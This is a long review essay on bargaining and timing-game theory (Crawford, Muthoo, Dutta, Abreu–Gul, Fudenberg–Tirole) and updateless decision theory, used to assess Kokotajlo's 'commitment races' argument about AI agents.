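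An arrangement in which both players commit to demanding 50 would not last either. Each could save the cost of commitment by not committing, and the other would then demand everything. With q = 0.9, the players reach an impasse 81% of the time and get 9.5 each on average, before paying for their commitments. They would have had 50 each if neither had been able to commit. The model has the structure of a race even though the commitments are simultaneous, because each side does what is best for itself and both end up far worse off.

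Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, set out when to expect this. Commitments must reduce the committing player's payoff only slightly, be irreversible, be possible only before the talks begin, and not be certain to succeed. In their own model, commitments lapse after every round, the players take turns to propose, and they reach agreement immediately. The proposer gains nothing by binding itself, since it can propose what it wants. The responder binds itself to the largest share that the proposer would rather concede than wait another round. If each round of waiting reduces the pie's value by 10%, committing barely reduces payoffs, and many rounds remain, the proposer gets about 47% of the pie and the responder 53%. Without commitments, the proposer would get about 53% and the responder 47%.

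In a 2011 paper, Dutta objects to the random device in the 2008 model. It is hard to think of something that makes a negotiator back down whatever the other side does, though easy to think of something that holds one to a demand. If both sides have demanded everything and can retreat without penalty, each would want to stick to its demand once it expected the other to yield. The model also assumes that the chance a commitment holds does not depend on how much either side has demanded.

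Dutta therefore let the cost of backing down range from zero to more than the pie is worth, and had both players learn both costs almost exactly before choosing. A greedier demand then strengthens the other side's commitment by making it harder for that side to back down. Impasse disappears if both players face the same uncertain cost. If their costs are independent, it disappears as long as high costs are at least as likely as under a uniform distribution from zero to the size of the pie.

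Much therefore depends on whether backing down carries an intermediate penalty. It usually does for a politician, but it may not for an AI system that has rewritten its own code, since the system either can still change course or can't. If Kokotajlo is right about how firmly machines could bind themselves, the all-or-nothing models describe machines better than they describe people, and in those models impasse is hard to avoid. Dutta also finds that impasse remains possible in the all-or-nothing case when both sides face exactly the same penalty. Two copies of one AI system might be in that position. Their commitments would hold or fail together, so if both demanded everything, they would reach an impasse with probability q instead of q².

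With more than two parties, the voting rule affects whether simultaneous commitments lead to waste. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, players declare before each round that they will reject anything below a certain share, and the declarations bind with a fixed probability. If everyone must consent, a wasteful equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if commitments bind often enough and there are few enough players. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient, probably because the others can leave out a player who has committed to demanding too much.

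### A known price for backing down

Crawford's model and the 2008 model explain why talks break down, but not who gets what. As Tatur points out, they can't predict the compromise because they assume it. Models in which what a party loses by backing down is known in advance can predict who gets what, but they don't explain why talks break down.

In Muthoo (1996), *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, two players each demand a share at the same time. A player who accepts less than it demanded bears a penalty that grows with the size of the concession, and both players know both penalties. If the demands are incompatible, the players settle on the Nash bargaining solution, calculated from the value of each share minus any penalty for accepting it. The game has a single equilibrium, and a player's share is larger when each further unit of concession would add more to its penalty.

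Suppose that two players are dividing 100 units and care only about the size of their shares, and that for each unit conceded, player 1 loses a further 3 units and player 2 a further 1. At an even split, giving up one unit would make player 1 lose four units, or 8% of its share, and player 2 two units, or 4%. Under the Nash solution, the player who would lose the smaller fraction concedes, so player 1 can raise its demand and player 2 will yield until the split is about 67 to 33, where both would lose 6%. In general, the shares are in the ratio (1 + r₁) to (1 + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the players' extra losses per unit conceded.

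The demands in this equilibrium are compatible, so neither player has to back down. Commitment changes how the surplus is divided, but none of it is lost. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, attributes this efficiency to the assumption that both players know all the costs of backing down. Muthoo's model is therefore a counterexample to the idea that two committed bargainers must fail to agree. They fail when they misjudge each other's resolve or have to act without knowing it.

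### When a greedy demand helps the other side

Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle*, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, combines the moves in Crawford's model with the known costs in Muthoo's, and lets bargaining continue indefinitely. In each round, both players demand a share. If the demands are incompatible, each player either sticks to their own or accepts the other's offer, and accepting carries a cost that grows with the gap between the demands. If both stick, they make new demands in another round, when the pie is worth less to them.

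The one-round version in Dutta's thesis shows the main mechanism, which is that a player who demands too much gives the other a reason to stick to its own demand. Suppose that an impasse gives both players zero, and that a player who backs down loses one unit for each unit by which the two demands together exceed 100. If player 1 demands 80, player 2 can demand 45, which makes the excess 25. Player 2 will then certainly stick, because backing down would get it 20 and lose it 25. Player 1 would get 55 and lose 25, which is still better than an impasse, so it backs down and player 2 gets its 45. A demand of 60 is safe, because player 2 would have to demand more than 80 before it was sure to stick, and player 1 will not yield to any demand above 70.

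In the full model, with two equally patient players, the same cost of one unit rules out shares above 67. A cost of 10 leaves only shares between 47.6 and 52.4, and a cost of 100 leaves 49.75 to 50.25. As the cost of backing down grows without limit, a single division remains. In that division, a player's share increases with its patience and its cost of backing down, relative to the other player's. If a round's delay reduces the pie's value to player 1 by twice as much as to player 2, and backing down is equally costly for both, player 1 gets half as much as player 2.

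This division is the Kalai bargaining solution, which Ehud Kalai described in 1977. Under it, the ratio of the players' gains stays the same however the pie changes, unlike under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution favoured by one of Kokotajlo's AIs. Dutta borrows an example from Kalai in which two people divide 100 chips. If each chip is worth a dollar to either of them, they take 50 each. If player 1 can cash its chips for three dollars each, it gets 25 chips and player 2 gets 75, so that both make $75. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would still give each player 50 chips.

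Nash's game therefore leads to different divisions depending on which small imperfection one adds. Uncertainty about the size of the pie leads to the Nash solution, and a little room to back down leads to the Kalai solution. This supports one part of Kokotajlo's story, that two capable AIs could each derive a fair division from sound game theory and arrive at different ones.

The single division holds only for players whom Dutta calls familiar. They never follow a plan that leaves both worse off than another plan they would follow at some other point in the same talks. Strangers may both make incompatible demands for several rounds, because each expects the other to do so and would lose by yielding alone. With a cost of one unit and a 10% loss of value per round, they can waste up to three rounds before they split the pie evenly. Each has to demand at least 91 in the first round, 79 in the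 second and 65 in the third. If they demanded any less, one side could gain by asking for slightly less still and making the other yield. The demands fall as agreement gets closer, much as in real negotiations.

If the penalty for backing down is 10 instead of 1, the players can waste 17 rounds, by which time the pie has lost five-sixths of its value. Firmer commitment therefore narrows the range of outcomes for players who know each other and makes longer delays possible for strangers. Two AI systems from rival developers that had never dealt with each other would be more like the strangers.

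Each demand in this model lasts only one round. Dutta defends this assumption with the example of talks between Canada and the United States over Arctic waters in the 1980s. Canada at first claimed sovereignty in public, which left it little room to compromise. In a later round it avoided the word "sovereignty" and could make concessions. Kokotajlo's AIs have no later round in which to make them. When commitments last longer, delay is harder to avoid. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen 2014), commitments expire at random, and the talks become a war of attrition.

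### How much of the race is already here

The charge of renaming is right about claim 3, that commitments made in ignorance of each other can be disastrous. This literature already contains the claim in a stronger form than Kokotajlo's post. His AIs clash because at least one of them has wrongly guessed the other's demand, whereas Crawford's players clash with probability q² even though they know each other's demands and the odds. The older work also has theorems on when impasse is unavoidable, merely possible or ruled out, and the 2019 post has nothing comparable.

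Claim 1 is that whoever commits first gains. Nobody is first in a simultaneous game, so this gain can appear only as the advantage of being the only one to commit. That advantage tempts the players in the worked example. Muthoo and Dutta add that when both commit, the player who would lose more by retreating gets the larger share, regardless of speed.

The models capture the joint loss in claim 2 but not the hurry to commit. The 2008 model predicts that both sides will commit, although both would be better off if neither could. It cannot predict that they will commit early, because they can commit at only one moment. Models in which the players choose when to commit are a separate branch of the theory.

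AI systems might not fit the assumptions behind these results. All the models assume that the players know the rules, the amount to be divided and the odds that a commitment will hold. An AI system might have no reliable estimate of how firmly another had bound itself. In the models, each side also chooses its demand without knowing the other's. A system that could read or predict the other's reasoning would no longer be making a simultaneous choice.

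These models are reassuring mostly because players can back down. In Dutta's model, familiar players reach one predictable agreement even when backing down carries an enormous penalty, as long as it remains possible. If an AI and its opponent both deleted that option from their code, they would be playing Nash's original game, where any division is an equilibrium and so is failing to agree.

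## Is a commitment race a war of attrition or a race to move first?

In a demand game both sides commit at the same moment, so neither can commit before the other. Game theorists study races with *timing games*, in which each player chooses when to act. There are two main kinds. In a *war of attrition*, each player loses something by waiting, but the one who gives in later wins. In a *preemption game*, the player who acts first wins, but acting early has a drawback. Kokotajlo's agents want to be first, which suggests a preemption game. But two drivers who have both announced that they will go straight, and can still swerve, are in a war of attrition.

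### Who gives in first

The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the war of attrition to explain how animals can settle a dispute by display, without a fight. In his model, from *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974), two animals want the same thing, such as a territory, and the one that displays longer gets it. The prize is worth V, and each animal loses c for every minute of display until one of them leaves.

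No fixed leaving time can be stable in a population. If every animal left after the same few minutes, one that stayed slightly longer would always win. If they all stayed so long that the display cost more than V/2, each would lose on average, since it wins only half the time, and an animal that left at once would do better. Stable behaviour therefore has to be random. Suppose that an animal's opponent leaves at a rate of h per minute. Staying for one more short moment costs the animal c times that moment and brings it V with a probability of h times that moment. Staying and leaving are equally good only if hV = c, so

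h = c/V.

If the prize is worth 10 and each animal loses 1 for every minute of display, each leaves at a rate of 0.1 a minute. The contest ends when either animal leaves, which happens at a rate of 0.2 a minute, so it lasts five minutes on average. Each animal therefore loses an average of 5 by displaying and wins the prize half the time, for an expected gain of zero. Together, the two animals lose as much by displaying, on average, as the prize is worth.

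Maynard Smith also asked whether an animal should announce how long it will stay, if it cannot change its mind afterwards. Announcing helps only against an opponent that adapts to it, as Kokotajlo's "cowards" do. If an animal announces that it will stay until its losses exceed V, an opponent that adapts will not compete. But if the opponent ignores the announcement and leaves at random as before, the announcer gets zero on average, like everyone else. Ignoring an announcement can still be a mistake, because against an opponent that never leaves, an animal that keeps to the random rule loses V on average and wins nothing, when it could have left at once and lost nothing. Maynard Smith's argument works for a population in which announcers are rare.

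A visible difference between the two animals can also settle the contest without any waiting, even if it doesn't affect which could hold out longer. For example, the animal that arrives second at a territory may always retreat, though the opposite convention would be just as stable. The first to arrive can win without having committed itself to anything, because both animals use the order of arrival as a tie-breaker.

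### When some bargainers never give in

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, found a war of attrition inside ordinary bargaining. Two players divide a pie and can make offers very frequently. Each may be irrevocably stubborn, always demanding a particular share and rejecting anything less. A player who isn't stubborn can pretend to be, but making a different offer would expose the pretence. Abreu and Gul prove that a player exposed in this way does no better than by accepting the other's demand. So each player effectively chooses between holding out and giving in.

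Suppose that player i demands a share a_i, player j demands a_j, and the two add up to more than the whole pie. Player j gets a_j if i gives in and 1 − a_i if j gives in. The prize for outlasting i is the difference, a_i + a_j − 1. While j waits, it forgoes the interest on the share it could have had immediately, which is r_j(1 − a_i) per unit of time, where r_j is j's discount rate. Putting these two quantities in place of V and c gives the rate at which i gives in:

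r_j(1 − a_i)/(a_i + a_j − 1).

If both players demand 60% and discount the future at 10% a year, each concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 0.2 a year. Ignoring stubborn types, the talks last 2.5 years on average. Each player expects to gain 40% of the pie, the same as by giving in on the first day, so the remaining 20% is lost to delay.

The possibility of stubbornness limits how long a player who isn't stubborn will hold out. The longer a player holds out, the more likely that player is to be stubborn. If each player has a 1% chance of being stubborn at the start, then after 23 years without agreement each can be certain that the other is, and neither will ever give in. Both players are stubborn only one time in ten thousand, so nearly all the loss comes from delay and very little from permanent impasse.

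The player who speaks second can do better than copy the first one's demand. Suppose A has demanded 60% and B answers with 50%, with the same patience and the same 1% chance of stubbornness on each side. By the formula, A gives in at a rate of 0.4 and B at a rate of 0.5. Because B's rate is higher, B's holding out would convince A that B was stubborn sooner than A's holding out would convince B. In equilibrium, each must become certain at the same time that the other is stubborn. This requires A to give in immediately with a probability of 60%, so A gains nothing by having named the larger share first. If the chance of stubbornness is only one in a million, that probability rises to 94%.

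Abreu and Gul prove a more general result for players who are almost certainly not stubborn. The players' shares depend on their patience and the demands available to them, not on who spoke first. If many different demands are possible, delay also disappears, and the shares are inversely proportional to the discount rates. A player who discounts at 5% a year gets two thirds of the pie against one who discounts at 10%. In the example of two 60% demands, the delay persists only because the players are exactly alike and neither can choose a smaller demand.

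These players are born stubborn or merely pretend to be, so none of them truly commits. Kambe (1994), in *Bargaining with Imperfect Commitment*, came closer to Schelling's account. The players first choose any demand, and each then has a known probability of becoming stuck with its demand, like a union leader who finds a pledge impossible to abandon. When the probability is small and equal for both players, they again divide the pie according to patience. Otherwise, a player has more bargaining power if it is more patient or more likely to become stuck. According to the journal version, *Bargaining with imperfect commitment* (1999), the players may agree immediately even though either could become stuck.

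### Acting before the other side does

Preemption reverses these incentives. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies two firms that each decide when to adopt an invention. Waiting makes adoption cheaper, but the first firm to adopt gains an advantage over the other.

The same reasoning applies to commitment. Suppose two sides, A and B, will divide 100 units in talks a few years from now. If one commits first, it gets 60 and the other gives way and takes 40. If neither commits, each gets 50. The side that commits first loses 2 units for every month it does so before the talks, perhaps because committing closes off other plans. If A intends to commit one month ahead, it expects to keep 58. B would get only 40, so B prefers to commit slightly earlier, and A then wants to commit earlier still. This process stops at ten months,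 when the side that commits first loses 20 units and keeps 40, the same as the other side. Both would have had 50 if neither had been able to commit. Fudenberg and Tirole proved that the threat of preemption equalises the two firms' gains in this way.

This rush doesn't end in a clash, because each side sees the other's commitment in time to give way. The danger is greater when the chance to commit arrives suddenly. *Quick or Persistent?* (2015) gives the equilibrium for two firms that find themselves in a situation where leading is already better than following. Applied to the example, suppose that commitment becomes possible only just before the talks, when it costs nothing, and that both sides get zero if both commit. One can picture a series of very short rounds, in each of which both sides commit with probability α, until at least one has done so. The two choices are equally good when

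α = (leader's payoff − follower's payoff)/(leader's payoff − payoff from a clash).

Here each side commits in any round with probability α = (60 − 40)/(60 − 0) = 1/3. Both commit with probability 1/9 and exactly one does with probability 4/9, so one race in five ends in a clash. Each side again gets the follower's payoff of 40 on average. If AI systems gained the ability to bind themselves all at once, their situation would be closer to this case than to the ten-month rush.

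Preemption games do not always produce a rush. Fudenberg and Tirole found that the two firms can both wait and adopt late if the gain from preemption is small enough. If any commitment in the example costs an extra 15 units, whatever its date, the leader can keep at most 45. That is less than the 50 it would get if both waited, so neither side commits as long as it expects the other to wait. But a side that expects the other to commit would rather lead and get up to 45 than follow and get 40. Each side then tries to commit before the other, which pushes the commitment back to two and a half months before the talks, where leading is again worth 40. Both outcomes are equilibria because, as in Schelling's model of surprise attack, each side has more reason to act the more it expects the other to act.

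A race also requires that both sides would gain by leading. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015) finds that the pressure to act arises in periods when both firms have a first-mover advantage. A known head start can prevent a race altogether. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small lead can sometimes keep rivals out, depending on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader.

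### Two firms that both want to lead

In a preemption game, the players choose when to act but not what to commit to. In a 1990 model by the economists Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky, two firms choose both the timing and the content of their commitments. Suppose each firm decides how much to produce, and the profit on each unit is 12 minus the firms' total output. If the firms choose simultaneously, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm commits first, it produces 6 and the other does best to produce 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower 9. If both commit to 6, neither earns anything.

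In one version of the game, the firms first choose whether to move early or late, and each learns the other's choice before setting its output. Moving early earns a firm 18 instead of 16 if the other moves late, and 16 instead of 9 if the other moves early. Both firms therefore move early, and neither leads. Since each knows this before setting its output, each produces 4 and earns 16, the same as if both had moved late, so rushing neither helps nor harms them. *Stackelberg versus Cournot equilibrium* (1999) examines which market conditions lead firms to move simultaneously and which lead them to move in sequence, and finds that simultaneous moves predominate.

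In the other version, a firm that moves early must fix its output before it knows whether its rival is doing the same. If each firm can only commit to 6 or wait, this is Chicken. The firms could also both commit to 4, but each would do at least as well by waiting, because it could then adjust if its rival chose a different amount. If neither firm randomises, the plausible outcomes are therefore that one commits and the other waits, but Hamilton and Slutsky could not tell which firm would lead.

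Van Damme and Hurkens (1996) took up that question in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*. They say that Schelling inspired their work and that he pointed out the trade-off between commitment and flexibility but did not solve the game. Their answer relies on *risk dominance*, a criterion that Harsanyi and Selten devised for choosing the less risky of two equilibria. By this criterion, the firm with lower costs leads. Suppose the low-cost firm's profit per unit is still 12 minus total output, while the other's is 10 minus total output. If the low-cost firm commits to its leader's output instead of waiting, it gains 2.7 if the other waits and loses 9 if the other commits too. The high-cost firm gains only 0.9 or loses 6.25 in the same situations. Both firms can commit at the same time, so speed does not decide who leads.

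The two versions differ in whether a firm learns, before it fixes the terms of its own commitment, that the other firm is also moving early. If it does, rushing to commit does no harm. This is consistent with Schelling's example of the crossing letters, in which each party signs before receiving the other's offer.

### First a rush, then attrition

A commitment race can involve both kinds of timing game, one after the other. Before either side has committed, each wants to act first, which makes it a preemption game. If both commit to incompatible demands and can still back down, each then wants the other to give in, which is a war of attrition. If they can't back down, the result is an impasse instead. Game theorists already had a framework that covered both kinds of game. According to *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026), it dates from 2008, when Park and Smith described a class of timing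 games in which a player's reward depends on its place in the order of stopping.

How the players act in the first stage depends on what they expect from the second. Suppose that 60 is the only demand to which either side can commit. If both commit and can back down, the war of attrition leaves each with 40 on average, as in the earlier example. A follower would also get 40, so a player does no worse by clashing than by following. Putting 40 into the formula as the payoff from a clash gives α = 1, so both commit immediately and then lose an average of 20 units between them to delay. If neither can back down, they clash only one time in five but lose all 100 units when they do, so the average loss is again 20. The ten-month rush also wasted 20 units. In all three cases, competition to lead reduces both sides to the follower's payoff.

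When players can choose their demands freely and may be bluffing, the follower can answer with a more modest demand and will probably win, as B did with 50%, so neither player has much reason to hurry. A race therefore requires commitments so firm that the other side gives way instead of testing them. If claim 4 is right that AI systems can bind themselves more firmly than people, they have more to gain by being first.

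Claim 2, that all hurry to their joint loss, is therefore mostly a new name for an old idea. Schelling only implied it, but Fudenberg and Tirole proved 34 years before Kokotajlo's post that competition to be first can use up the whole gain from being first. The work that followed Hamilton and Slutsky applied the choice of timing to commitments themselves. The older theory is also more precise. It includes cases in which both sides wait, only one has reason to lead, or both move early and neither loses by it. *The Commitment Races problem* does not distinguish these from the dangerous cases. The literature on attrition does not support claim 2, because its players compete to hold out longest.

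### A race whose cost is ignorance

In the ten-month rush, the players lost part of the pie by committing early. In claim 6 they give up knowledge, because they commit before they have thought enough. Van Damme and Hurkens describe a 1992 model by Spencer and Brander that captures part of this problem. In it, a firm that moves early does not yet know how large the demand for its product will be. Two similar firms both move early if demand is fairly predictable and both wait if it is very uncertain, so ignorance can slow a race down. But the firms learn about demand simply by waiting, whereas Kokotajlo's agents have to think.

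*Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022), which appeared three years after Kokotajlo's post, comes closer. A player can spend time and money finding out which action is correct, but the opponent may act first. If the information is worth little and being preempted would be harmful, both act immediately. In other cases, a player may choose at random between acting and holding back. This makes it harder for the opponent to preempt and reduces what the opponent would gain by learning, sometimes so much that the opponent stops learning altogether. In this model, learning which action is correct never weakens a player's position.

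Learning from the other side can even remove the reason to race. In *A Competitive Duopoly where Information Spillovers can be Mutually Advantageous*, a firm that enters a market second learns about demand from the first, and both may do better than if they had raced. In Kokotajlo's race, by contrast, an agent that learns of the other's commitment thinks it must adapt and gets the smaller share.

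*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game* (Carvalho and Santos-Pinto, 2013) assumes that some firms in Hamilton and Slutsky's second version reason through more steps than others. With a realistic average number of steps, the equilibria with one leader and one follower disappear, and some firms delay. However, each firm's depth of reasoning is fixed, so firms cannot choose between thinking for longer and committing sooner.

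No published model appears to let agents choose how long to think when thinking both improves their commitments and may reveal the other side's. The first part, in which thinking improves commitments, can be modeled with tools that existed in 1985. In the earlier example of dividing 100 units, suppose that a commitment made without any thought has a 50% chance of being a mistake, such as a demand that the other side cannot meet. After a mistake, the talks fail and both sides get nothing. Each month of thought halves the chance of a mistake, and the talks are far enough away for the agents to remove nearly all of it.

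If b is the chance of a mistake, leading is worth 60(1 − b) units and following 40(1 − b). Leading is better however large b is, so the agents commit without thinking. They clash one time in five, as before, and in half of the other cases the leader makes a mistake, so the talks fail 60% of the time and each agent expects 20 units. Five months of thought would have cut the risk of a mistake to below 2%. But they cannot both simply wait that long, because once mistakes are rare, an agent gets nearly 60 units by committing alone and only 50 from an even split.

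The result changes if a mistake harms only the agent that made it. If the follower got its 40 units whether or not the leader made a mistake, neither agent would want to lead until b had fallen to one third, which takes about 18 days. So the rush is worst when mistakes harm both sides, because an agent cannot escape the harm by letting the other go first. Claim 6 therefore holds, but only as a consequence of ordinary preemption theory, with thinking treated simply as something that takes time.

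The second half would be new. The model would have to specify how likely an agent is to work out the other's commitment at each stage of its thinking, and what it then does. It would also need a different way to order the players' moves. Timing games place moves on a shared clock, but an agent that can predict another's decision may have to respond to a commitment the other has not yet made.

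## What changes when the race is over who reasons less about the other?

An agent that predicts a commitment can respond to it before anyone has made it. Computer programs are the clearest case, because one program can read another's code and run it to see what it will do.

### Two programs that can run each other

Suppose programs A and B play Chicken with the payoffs used earlier, and each has a copy of the other's code. A runs B's code to find out what B does, then chooses the best response. B has only one line of code, which makes it go straight.

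A simulates B, finds that B goes straight, and swerves. B gets 1 and A gets −1, although A is the more sophisticated program. A would still swerve if it did its reasoning and fixed its move in March and B didn't start running until June, because A's choice depends on B's and not the other way around. Writers on decision theory say that B decides earlier in *logical time*, the order in which agents reason out each other's decisions, as distinct from clock time.

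Now suppose B's programmer replaces the one line with a copy of A's rule. A simulates B, the simulated B simulates A, and so on without end. Neither program reaches a decision unless it stops simulating. Suppose a program that stops early goes straight, and the other, if it is still simulating, detects this and swerves. If both keep simulating until time runs out, both swerve.

| | B keeps simulating | B stops and goes straight |
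|---|---|---|
| **A keeps simulating** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A stops and goes straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

This is Chicken again, with "stop thinking" in place of "throw out the steering wheel".

More computing power doesn't help the program that keeps simulating. In the comments on Abram Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), one reader proposes a program that swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will swerve. Another asks how a human should play against it if it has enough power to simulate the human's decisions. The human should go straight, because the program will predict this and swerve. The program takes the human's move as given and chooses the best response to it. It therefore doesn't use the deterrent that the first reader had suggested for a strong program, which was to crash into anyone who had become stubborn in order to exploit it.

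### When it pays not to look

If B's policy is already fixed, A can only gain by finding out what it is. When B goes straight no matter what, A loses 1 if it looks and 10 if it goes straight without looking. A has a reason not to look only if B's policy depends on whether A will look.

Suppose that with probability r, B predicts how A will decide, and goes straight if A is going to look but swerves if A is going to go straight without looking. With probability 1 − r, B goes straight whatever A does. Looking gets A −1 in both cases. Going straight without looking gets A an average of r − 10(1 − r), which is better than −1 only if r is above 9/11, or about 82%.

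B can make the same calculation. If each program is 90% sure that the other will adapt to it, each expects −0.1 from going straight without looking, compared with −1 from looking. Both therefore go straight, crash, and get −10. They crash because each is wrong about the other, as with Kokotajlo's two AIs and their definitions of bullying. If they had known each other's odds of stopping early, they would have been playing the game in the table. In that game's mixed equilibrium, they crash only one time in a hundred.

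Claims 5 and 6 together explain why such a mistake could persist. An agent would normally correct a wrong belief about its opponent by thinking about the opponent, but here each agent has a reason to avoid doing so.

### Agents that decide from their earlier beliefs

The idea of this race came out of attempts to repair a theory of rational choice, which often used a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $100. If it lands tails, they pay you $1,000, but only if they correctly predict that you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying loses you $100 and gains you nothing.

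Most theories of choice recommend keeping the money once you have seen heads. An *updateless* agent pays, because it follows the policy that looked best from its earlier beliefs, whatever it has learned since. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, or UDT, in 2009. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) counts choosing whole policies, rather than single acts, among two recent insights that point towards a better theory of choice.

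An updateless agent does well in Chicken against an ordinary one. It can adopt a policy of going straight even if the other driver does too, and an ordinary agent will swerve if it knows this. The updateless agent doesn't need to throw out its steering wheel, because its way of deciding has the same effect.

The theory runs into trouble when the payment depends on a mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even, rather than on a coin toss. An agent can learn this fact without observing anything, just by calculating for long enough. Its "earlier beliefs" must then be the beliefs it had before it did certain calculations, and it has to decide how much to calculate before it fixes its policy.

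### From 2009 to the coinage

*The Commitment Races problem* credits Garrabrant, Dai and Demski with the idea of the resulting race. Part of the idea goes back to a 2009 forum discussion about whether an agent could gain by using less computing power than its opponents. The discussion also gave a reason for doubt: if the opponents reason in the same way, an agent that decides to think less should expect them to have decided the same. Two exact copies can end up only in the top left or bottom right cell of the table above, so they do better to keep simulating. This argument does not apply to programs that reason differently.

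By 2016 the people working on the repair had a general design in which a first stage, with strictly limited computing, chooses a program that then runs with whatever computing becomes available later. They also saw that if the first stage is too short, it chooses on the basis of wild guesses, and if it is too long, it works out facts about other agents that weaken the agent's position. When several developers build such agents, each has a reason to make its own first stage shorter than would otherwise be best. This is essentially claim 6, three years before Kokotajlo's post.

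In late 2017, Demski worked out a version of the design in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent uses a *logical inductor*, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. The agent runs the inductor for a short time, picks a policy, and then runs the inductor for much longer while following that policy.

One of Demski's test cases shows how an agent can gain by deciding early. A predictor puts, say, $1 million in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box and leave a second one containing $1,000. The agent has far more computing power than the predictor and can work out whether the million is there. Whatever it finds, it gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The predictor can foresee this and leaves the closed box empty. If the agent instead fixes its policy early enough that the predictor can reproduce its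 reasoning, and before it knows what the predictor did, it chooses to take only the closed box and finds $1 million in it.

Demski nonetheless calls the method a "dirty trick". His results hold only in the limit, as the agent's computing power grows without bound, and he has no principled rule for how long the first stage should last. A shorter first stage lets the agent commit ahead of easier calculations, but the agent then takes longer to reach reasonable policies. He also doesn't know what happens when two such agents meet, though he expects the outcome to change dramatically if their first stages differ in length. The length of the first stage corresponds to the date of commitment in a preemption game, but Demski doesn't solve for the length each agent would choose.

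In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, published eight weeks before Kokotajlo's post, Demski concluded that UDT itself is at fault when there are several agents. An updateless agent tries to fix its policy before everyone else does and also to know how everyone else will react to it, and these aims conflict. When two such agents meet, Demski writes, "It's a race to make the most uninformed decision." Choosing a policy for every contingency is harder than choosing a single act, yet the agent has to do it faster and in ways simple enough for others to predict.

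An agent with unreliable early beliefs could in principle choose a policy of thinking longer before it commits. It could do this only if those beliefs at least reflected how unreliable they are, and Demski points out that logical inductors guarantee almost nothing about beliefs formed after a short time.

Demski also argues that updateless agents may lack common ground. People can often predict each other because they have lived in the same world and learned much the same things. Two updateless agents each decide using beliefs from before they learned those things, and nothing ensures that those beliefs are alike. He thinks agents have to learn about each other to settle on an equilibrium, which conflicts with deciding early. He adds that this part of his case conveys intuitions and is far from a proof.

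### The price of staying ignorant

An agent that avoids a calculation to protect its bargaining position also loses the result's other uses. It may need the digits of pi for engineering as well as for a bet. Facts about another agent are often useful too, for instance in finding a deal that suits both. So the agent has to weigh the general usefulness of any piece of knowledge against the influence that knowledge might give others.

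An agent can't simply learn everything and then ignore whatever would weaken it, because it has to pick out what to ignore, and by then it may have reason to act on what it knows. Suppose A learns that B will go straight, and only then asks whether to ignore this. A loses 10 if it ignores it and 1 if it accepts it, so A accepts it. If A had decided beforehand to ignore B's policy, it would have committed itself in ignorance after all.

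Defenders of updatelessness reply that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because nothing it learns can weaken its position. It can learn that B is going straight and then do what its earlier self would have wanted, which may be to go straight as well. This answers the worry about learning, but it makes the agent's choice depend on its earlier beliefs, which might be good but are by definition the ones it held after the least thought. In the example above, an agent that once thought the other driver was 90% likely to adapt will crash into one that doesn't, even though it sees the crash coming.

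It isn't obvious which kind of agent would do better over time. One that always responds to what it has learned avoids crashes but gets the smaller share from anyone who commits first, while one that never responds gets the larger share if its early beliefs were right and crashes if they were wrong. With the payoffs used here, never responding does better only if more than 82% of opponents adapt to it.

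### When a new possibility comes to mind

An agent's early beliefs may also leave out a possibility altogether. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin study an agent, Alice, who plays Chicken against a predictor. The predictor moves first, but it foresees Alice's policy perfectly and responds to it. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves, and −10 if they crash. If her policy is always to go straight, the predictor swerves.

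Some predictors, however, are "crazy" and go straight no matter what. If Alice thinks the chance of meeting one is p, going straight gives her an average payoff of −10p. A policy of swerving whenever the predictor goes straight gives her −1, because an ordinary predictor will foresee this and go straight. She should therefore go straight if p is below one in ten.

In the harder case, Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to go straight, and the possibility occurs to her only after she sees the predictor do the same. If she is closed-minded, she keeps to her plan and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If she settles on one half, going straight would have been worth −5, so she swerves.

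An ordinary predictor can foresee this too. It goes straight to make Alice think of crazy predictors, and she gives way to an opponent that would have backed down. Macé and colleagues use the example to show that an agent cannot, in general, both follow the policy that is best by its improved beliefs and be safe from others who manipulate what it becomes aware of. They prefer the first and accept that such an agent will sometimes be exploited.

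They leave open how an agent should set its beliefs once it has thought of something new, how it should treat what it learns by calculation, and when an open-minded agent would choose to become closed-minded. One possible reason to become closed-minded is that others can predict a closed mind more easily, which makes it a more effective commitment. An agent with that reason would want to close its mind early, and the race would start again. The forum's index page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* lists later posts by Demski from 2024 and 2025.

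### Older games in which knowledge hurts

Game theorists knew long before the idea of commitment races that information can harm the player who receives it. A person deciding alone can never expect to lose by receiving free information, since they can ignore it, but in a game other players may react to what that person knows. Morton Kamien, Yair Tauman and Shmuel Zamir analysed the value of information in such games in 1990.

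Suppose two people guess aloud, one after the other, whether a face-down card is red or black. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player names the colour the first did not, and each gets $3 on average. But if the first player looks at the card and the second knows it, the second copies her and each gets $2, so looking loses the first player $1 on average. If she had looked in secret, she would have won $6.

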